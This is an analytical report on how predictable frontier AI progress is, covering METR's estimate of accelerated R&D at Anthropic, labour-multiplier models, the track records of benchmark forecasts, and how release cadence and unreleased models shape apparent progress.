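Switching reinforcement learning methods could cause a jump, even though results can be predictable within a single training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing training methods. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling, and from the early part of one run they could predict how well the model would do after 100,000 processor hours. Some methods had higher ceilings than others, so a developer's old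 curve would not predict a jump that came from switching methods. The study mainly used mathematics problems, and long agent tasks may behave differently.

Gains from reinforcement learning also don't spread evenly to other skills. According to 80,000 Hours, many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models good at messier work. During 2025, they found that a model that got much better at mathematics couldn't suddenly book a flight or organise an event. A jump caused by reinforcement learning is therefore likely to be largest in the skills the developer trained, which fits the uneven gains of 2026.

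### Token budgets, scaffolds and checkpoints

A larger token budget lets an agent try more approaches and check its work. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there aren't enough chips to give every ordinary request ten or a hundred minutes. The first increase was therefore a one-time jump, and thinking time can rise only more slowly from there as chips get cheaper.

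According to dprkay, token spending by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost was a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable.

Testers can measure how much of a gain comes from the budget by running the old model with the new model's budget. They can check scaffolds the same way. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup alone raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, a gain that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new generation. If an older model gains as much from the same scaffold, the new generation didn't cause the rise. But some tools help only when the model is stronger. For example, a second agent that criticises the first one's work is useful only if it can find real faults.

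Later checkpoints usually bring smaller gains. METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes two unreleased models that share dates with public ones. Based on the shared dates, dprkay guesses that each unreleased model and its public counterpart are different checkpoints of the same pre-trained model. The unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

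A general index can understate a gain in one skill. "Model 2", one of these unreleased models, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised it for internal work and presumes it was several releases ahead, not a sibling of a public model. If so, the gain came from a specialised new model and is weak evidence of what a later checkpoint can add.

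### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can also increase the rate of progress by speeding up the research that produces better AI. The best outside evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the project with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

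METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
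| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has sped up rather than jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace. Including internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz thinks a single jump no longer explains the results.

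Progress can jump once and also be faster afterwards. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview to start affecting Anthropic's research raised the ratio to 1.69. Both figures come from informal fits to a few noisy points.

The cause is much less certain than the change of pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring as one of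 the biggest factors.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work. They also concern only one company. Epoch's index for the whole industry followed its earlier trend until the summer, and only the autumn releases hint at faster progress.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

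Doubling a company's rate of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of its researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be multiplying research labour at Anthropic by about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument begins with effective compute, the product of training compute and better software. AI helps mainly with the software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double:

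software speed-up = 1 + 1 ÷ (software's share of earlier progress)

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a software share of two-thirds to a half. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

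pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments keeps to its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so research that goes two to three times faster needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks a tenfold gain is a reasonable guess after several months of this.

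A tenfold gain is as if every researcher had ten working days in each calendar day. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

### Testing the assumptions

The result is sensitive to its inputs. The first row below assumes that software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress and that labour and compute have equal weight. Each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it. No row includes the extra allowance for harder ideas.

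| Assumption | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied half of earlier progress | 9 times |
| Software supplied 30% of earlier progress | 19 times |
| AI accounts for a pace of 1.7 times, not 2 | 4.2 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55, and experiment compute is double its old trend | 3.0 times |

Software's share of AI progress is hard to estimate. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions. Much of that progress may come from better data, or from methods that help only in large training runs.

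The figure of 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Cotra's wider range already allows for some of this uncertainty.

The last row reflects an objection by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic could also have expanded the compute it uses for experiments. It would have had good reason to, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. Tadepalli calculates that such an expansion would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below half. He infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives rather than from figures for what it bought. And if the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause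 of the acceleration.

Cobb-Douglas may also overstate how much labour can contribute, because it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Some experiments may need a minimum amount of compute however clever the researcher is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra labour barely helps. The acceleration doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

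Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up research. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models the effect using the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. In the simplest case, if AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, so a tenfold gain looks high. However, agents can still save time on tasks they don't finish alone, and Anthropic's agents may do better.

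Employees' estimates are higher. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

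These numbers may not measure what Cotra's model needs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a gain as fourfold only if the company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to have reached that level. People can also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 study, AI slowed software engineers down, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

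If AI has caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has plausibly increased research labour between threefold and twentyfold, and tenfold is a fair central guess. The assumed doubling is the weakest part of the argument. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the increase in research labour needed to explain it would be far smaller.

### Will the slope keep getting steeper?

Better AI provides more research labour, which leads to better AI. This loop is close to Yudkowsky's reactor, with research gains in place of neutrons, and whether it accelerates depends on how much progress each round brings. With AI doing all the research and compute fixed, each doubling of software performance would arrive sooner than the last if doubling research effort improved software by more than one doubling. Otherwise, progress would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

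Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's findings make an accelerating loop more likely. Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of research labour from about two years' worth of progress on its index, so the first part of the loop is much stronger than Davidson had believed. The evidence that extra labour overcomes compute shortages improved only slightly, and Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way".

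Full automation could greatly speed up progress, even if progress did not keep accelerating afterwards. Using an earlier model, Forethought estimated that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

Such a change would probably not arrive with a single model. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new assistant, and dprkay guesses that improvements to pre-training take three to six months to show up in finished models. The gains would be spread across many checkpoints and releases, so progress would appear to accelerate gradually. People outside the company could still see a jump if it used its best models internally for months before releasing one.

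## How well have forecasters predicted the next models?

Progress should be easier to predict the more gradual it is, so published forecasts are a fairly direct test of how gradual it has been. Forecasters have extended trends over time, calculated agents' scores from measures of general ability, and pooled the guesses of hundreds of people. These methods have predicted benchmark scores up to a year ahead reasonably well, though some forecasts were too high and others too low. Forecasts of when AI will cross some practical threshold have been much less reliable.

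### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method needs only release dates and past scores. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of models that set records and extends it to a later date. Epoch AI compared eight curves for this method by fitting them to earlier models and checking their predictions against later ones.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated past trends to forecast AI capabilities at the end of the year. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's median forecast was 169. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for METR's 50% time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

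The time-horizon forecast depended heavily on where the trend began. The table applies a year of growth to Opus 4.5's horizon, using the doubling times that METR calculated from its original tasks.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the middle row. The last row was above even the 80th percentile, although it came from the same tests.

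By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and now guessed a horizon of over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours in September was well above the January median. But the March guess could prove too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 by the end of December would take a doubling every three months, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. METR has also changed its tasks since January, so nobody can score either forecast exactly.

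The ECI forecast did better for most of the year. Growth of 15.5 points a year from mid-January implies a score of about 164 in early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the forecast for the end of December. Five points is about four months of progress at the pace Cotra assumed, though Epoch's change of method may account for some of the gap.

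### A jump that didn't come

Ryan Greenblatt had thought that expanded reinforcement learning might produce a model with an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was nearly two doublings short of that, and Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. No model had a measured horizon above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months after GPT-5.

Greenblatt also noted that the faster growth of 2025 could have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by a return to roughly the historical pace. Later models help to show whether the faster growth continued. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes. Over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the historical doubling time of 210 days predicts growth to about 13 hours, while the 2025 doubling time of 135 days predicts 27 hours. Astra's reported horizon is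 40 hours, which the faster trend would have reached less than three months later, so the higher pace seems to have lasted.

Someone who extended the 2025 trend would therefore have made fairly accurate forecasts more than a year ahead, without anticipating any particular model. But it was hard to know in August 2025 that this was the right trend to extend.

### From general ability to agent scores

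Another approach starts from the tests that developers already run on every model. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80%. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

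To predict how well a model will do as an agent, the researchers fitted this formula to models that had already taken an agent benchmark:

agent score = logistic(a × general ability + b × reasoning + c × programming + d)

The researchers held out the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. A formula fitted only to much weaker models predicted the held-out scores closely. Programming ability had a large weight in the formula for both benchmarks.

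Three held-out results are not many, but Ruan and colleagues also ran a stricter test on several non-agent tasks. They published their fitted formulas for these tasks in May 2024 and checked the formulas against 20 newer models four months later. The predictions held up even for tasks such as three-digit subtraction, which earlier researchers had called emergent.

This method answers only part of the question, because someone has to test the new model before using the formula. It can show that a model's skill as an agent is in line with its general ability, but it can't predict when a model of that ability will arrive.

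Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the missing step. They predicted general ability from the release date and then the benchmark score from general ability:

general ability = c × release date + d

benchmark score = logistic(e × general ability + f)

They tried two measures of general ability: the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They also tried starting from training compute instead of the date, and skipping the middle step, which made six methods in all.

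To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points, across six benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
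| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When the method included general ability, the release date worked best as a starting point. This is useful because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. However, the six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following rather than agent abilities, and some test periods lasted only two months.

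Pimpale and colleagues based their agent forecasts on Elo ratings because nearly every frontier model has one. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed the forecast by 33 percentage points, several times the typical error in their tests.

### What 421 forecasters expected

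Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 participants' predictions with what happened. Most participants had some experience in AI, but they were not representative of experts, since half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table also includes Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the same date. These forecasts assume the best public scaffolds, except on RE-Bench.

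| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecasters' median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

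The crowd and the formula made nearly the same mistakes on two benchmarks. Both were six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. Human bias is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert, the crowd was almost exactly right and the formula was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted it almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era, and had warned that this might make it too cautious. They expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026, a year later than they did. (The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.)

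The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but only because it combined answers given before and after a jump in the best score. About a week after Cotra answered the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised that score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those given afterwards was around 10% above it. The earlier respondents had not foreseen the jump, and the later ones expected slightly too much further progress.

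The forecasters judged their uncertainty well on the benchmarks but less well on revenue. Many gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. For the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did, because revenue reached $30.4 billion, far above the median forecast of $16 billion. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

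A forecast can also be nearly right about when agents will reach a score but wrong about how they get there. Pimpale and colleagues expected a smooth rise, with the best agents reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. At the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, about six points below their curve. Scores then leapt past 90% in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

### The record of *AI 2027*

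*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of rapid progress. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's own scenario with events and estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

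The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is scored. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI Futures Project's forecasting model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group published alongside the scenario. That curve contained an error. The overall figure of 65% also depends on weighting. The group averaged across categories, while a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, largely because nearly half of them concerned computing power.

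The group's expected dates changed considerably during 2026. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a spread of more than two years even though the three share a model and much of their evidence. They also estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

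The latest revision came in November, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which they say put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Under their own model, then less than three months old, a speed-up that large by November had a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only an even chance of reaching that point before 2029.

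The new dates deserve less confidence than the group's benchmark forecasts. They depend heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for one company, and the group's different extrapolations from it range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than a year after finding its scenario too fast, the group found that one important part of it was too slow.

### Why thresholds are harder to predict

An average score over many tasks is easier to forecast than the score on any one task, because forecasting errors on single tasks partly cancel out. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that training compute predicted language models' combined score on a large collection of tasks, but not their scores on individual tasks. But whether an agent is good enough for a practical use often depends on just a few tasks.

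The 2025 survey included some threshold questions. Forecasters gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in four areas by the end of the year:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
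| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecasts on the three resolved questions score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove a lack of skill. The same people had done well at forecasting benchmark scores, but Epoch AI thinks that for biological and similar risks they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The persuasion question was also hard to forecast because a company can change the threshold itself.

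Longer records of forecasts about specific events are also mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. The report grades its own predictions, and a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold each prediction was.

Even a good forecast of the average leaves a lot of doubt about which model will cross a threshold. Suppose agents could do a certain job as soon as they reached a known score on the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model in mid-2026 covers about seven months of progress, so agents could reach that score at any point in a seven-month window. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record-setting reasoning model appeared about every seven weeks, so any of roughly four successive models could be the first to reach it.

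The score an agent needs for a job is unknown and differs between jobs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI in September but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the overall leader would have picked the wrong model for a coding threshold. Neither of the two models at the top of the index in November met Epoch's standard for an employee in Hong's tests, so even a forecaster who had predicted both their scores exactly would not know what score an agent needs to meet that standard.

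## Do shorter release cycles make progress smoother?

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no model beat it on the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year. Since the first reasoning models came out, models have set a new record about every seven weeks. When records come more often, each one is a smaller step, so agents' progress may look more gradual than it used to partly because companies release models more often.

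### How often the companies release

The table lists the main releases of the three leading companies. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes general-purpose models that were the company's strongest available to everyone at the time, and leaves out previews, small models and models specialized for coding. For Google, it gives the month when the first model of each Gemini version appeared.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
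|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 (Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1 (5 Dec) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 (Feb), Gemini 2.0 (Dec) |
| 2025 | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.5 (Mar), Gemini 3 (Nov) |
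| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 (by Apr), Gemini 3.5 (May), Gemini 4 (by Nov) |

The release dates for OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site that tracks software versions. Those for Anthropic's models come from the company's *Release notes* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and, for models before August 2025, from the wiki page *Anthropic's large language models* on systems-analysis.ru.

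The typical gap for a year is the average number of days between each release that year and the company's previous one. OpenAI's gaps in 2026 were 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, which average 68 days, or 2.2 months.

| Year | New whole numbers, all three companies | Other releases, all three companies | OpenAI's average gap | Anthropic's average gap | Google's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
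| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 7.8 months | 4.1 months | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 months | 3.7 months | about 6 months |
| 2025 | 3 | 8 | 3.0 months | 2.6 months | about 6 months |
| 2026 | 3 | 11 | 2.2 months | 1.9 months | under 4 months |

Nearly all of the speeding up is in the point updates. New whole numbers now arrive about once a year at all three companies. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after 13 months, and Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* calls the start of the company's fifth model generation, followed Claude 4 after 13 months too. The waits before those were longer, at 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 15 months from Claude 3 to Claude 4. (If o1 counts as a generation of its own, OpenAI's 29 months become 21 and 8.)

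These counts depend on debatable choices. Anthropic launched Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as cheaper models that came close to its best, and including them would cut its average gap in 2026 to about six weeks. OpenAI has also changed what it calls a generation. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reports that any new number marks a new generation under the naming system OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. By that definition, OpenAI releases several generations a year.

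### The gain per release

If the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, the gain from one release to the next depends only on the gap between them:

gain per release = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that releases a model every six months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, with each release. One that releases every two months multiplies it by 2^(2 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.5.

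Suppose both companies start with an agent that has an eight-hour horizon. Six months later, the first releases an agent with a 25-hour horizon. The second also has a 25-hour agent by then, but its customers have already used agents with horizons of 12 and 17 hours. Their progress is the same, but the first company appears to have released a new generation, while the second appears to have made a series of modest updates. People who upgrade only to whole-number versions, released a year apart, would see the horizon grow tenfold each time.

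The gain per release has shrunk less than the time between releases because progress has also sped up. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons doubled about every six months in 2024. OpenAI averaged 6.5 months between releases that year, so a typical release roughly doubled the horizon. In 2026, OpenAI's releases were a third as far apart, but a typical release multiplied the horizon by about 1.5.

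Gaps in testing can make the steps look large again. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had not published a horizon. If a company releases a model every two months and METR measures every third one, METR's chart will show 3.2-fold steps.

Shorter release cycles don't affect how many months ahead of trend a model is, because that calculation subtracts the time since the last release. Frequent releases can split a gradual rise into smaller steps, but they don't remove a real jump. Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 and was still about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend line.

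### Counting releases instead of progress

Release frequency can also distort the trend. Lewis imagines that every other laboratory gives up and that Anthropic has one very strong model ready, "Claude Cthulhu". A chart plots the rank of each new best model, so the line rises by one place per release. If Anthropic releases nothing until it launches Cthulhu on 1 January 2027, the line rises by one place in about six months, and progress seems to have slowed. If Anthropic instead divides the same improvement into 100 small upgrades, ending with Cthulhu on the same day, the line rises by 100 places and progress seems to have surged at an unprecedented rate, even though the best model on 1 January is the same in both cases.

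Few people chart AI progress by rank, but any curve that treats each release as one data point has a milder form of the problem. A month with five releases influences the curve five times as much as a month with one.

Epoch AI corrects for this by daily interpolation. It draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day, so each day counts once, however many models came out. Suppose the record was 150 on 1 January and 156 on 1 July. The interpolated record at the start of April is then about 153. If the company had also released models scoring 152 in March and 154 in May, the line would be almost identical. Epoch also used interpolated values when it checked some of its curves' predictions, so that periods with many releases would not dominate the results.

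Interpolation fills the gap between two records with smooth progress, so it can't show whether the actual progress was smooth. If the company in this example made no progress until a breakthrough in June, its chart would still show six months of steady climbing.

Benchmark scores also contain some random error, and the frontier is the highest score so far, so more releases mean more chances of a lucky score. If the errors are independent and typically about two points, the best of two equally good models will score about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten will score about 3.1 points too high. The difference equals about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. A company that publishes more models therefore appears slightly further ahead, even if none of them is better.

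### Models inside the companies

A release date shows when outsiders got a model, which can be long after its developer had it. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get this model for months.

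The waits seem to have shortened since then. According to Redwood Research, competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, so staff probably don't learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement and 15 weeks before the general release of Fable 5. During the restricted period, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported heavy internal use of the model for coding, generating data and other agent work. Two unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart were only about three weeks of progress ahead of the public models with the same dates.

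An average of these examples would be unreliable, because some count the wait from the end of pre-training and others from the first use by staff. A shorter wait can also leave the public as far behind as a longer one used to. When horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month wait put a company's staff one doubling ahead of the public. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 15-week wait puts them almost as far ahead.

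### Restricted releases and unnamed updates

Some models reach a few customers long before everyone else. The scores below are Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems than SWE-bench Verified, as collected by systems-analysis.ru.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Everyone | 53.4% |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 77.8% |
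| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Everyone | 64.3% |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Everyone | 69.2% |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | 80.0% |

Anthropic's partners saw the score rise by 24 points in one step. Ordinary customers saw it rise by 11, 5 and 11 points over four months and ended up slightly higher. The order of releases gave customers three moderate steps instead of one large leap. Lewis's hundred upgrades would have the same effect on a larger scale.

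Even after a general release, the public may not get all of a model's abilities. Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. In November, Fable 5.2 was still passing flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, a model from May. Users without special permission have therefore had little chance to see how far Claude's hacking skills have advanced since May. If Anthropic relaxed the filter, these users would see the progress of several models all at once.

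Governments can also interrupt access to a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later under a US export-control directive, and began to restore access only on 1 July. A chart of release dates would show the launch but not the weeks afterward when most people could not use the model.

Developers also change models without renaming them. When Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added another 13 points. Likewise, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had never completed.

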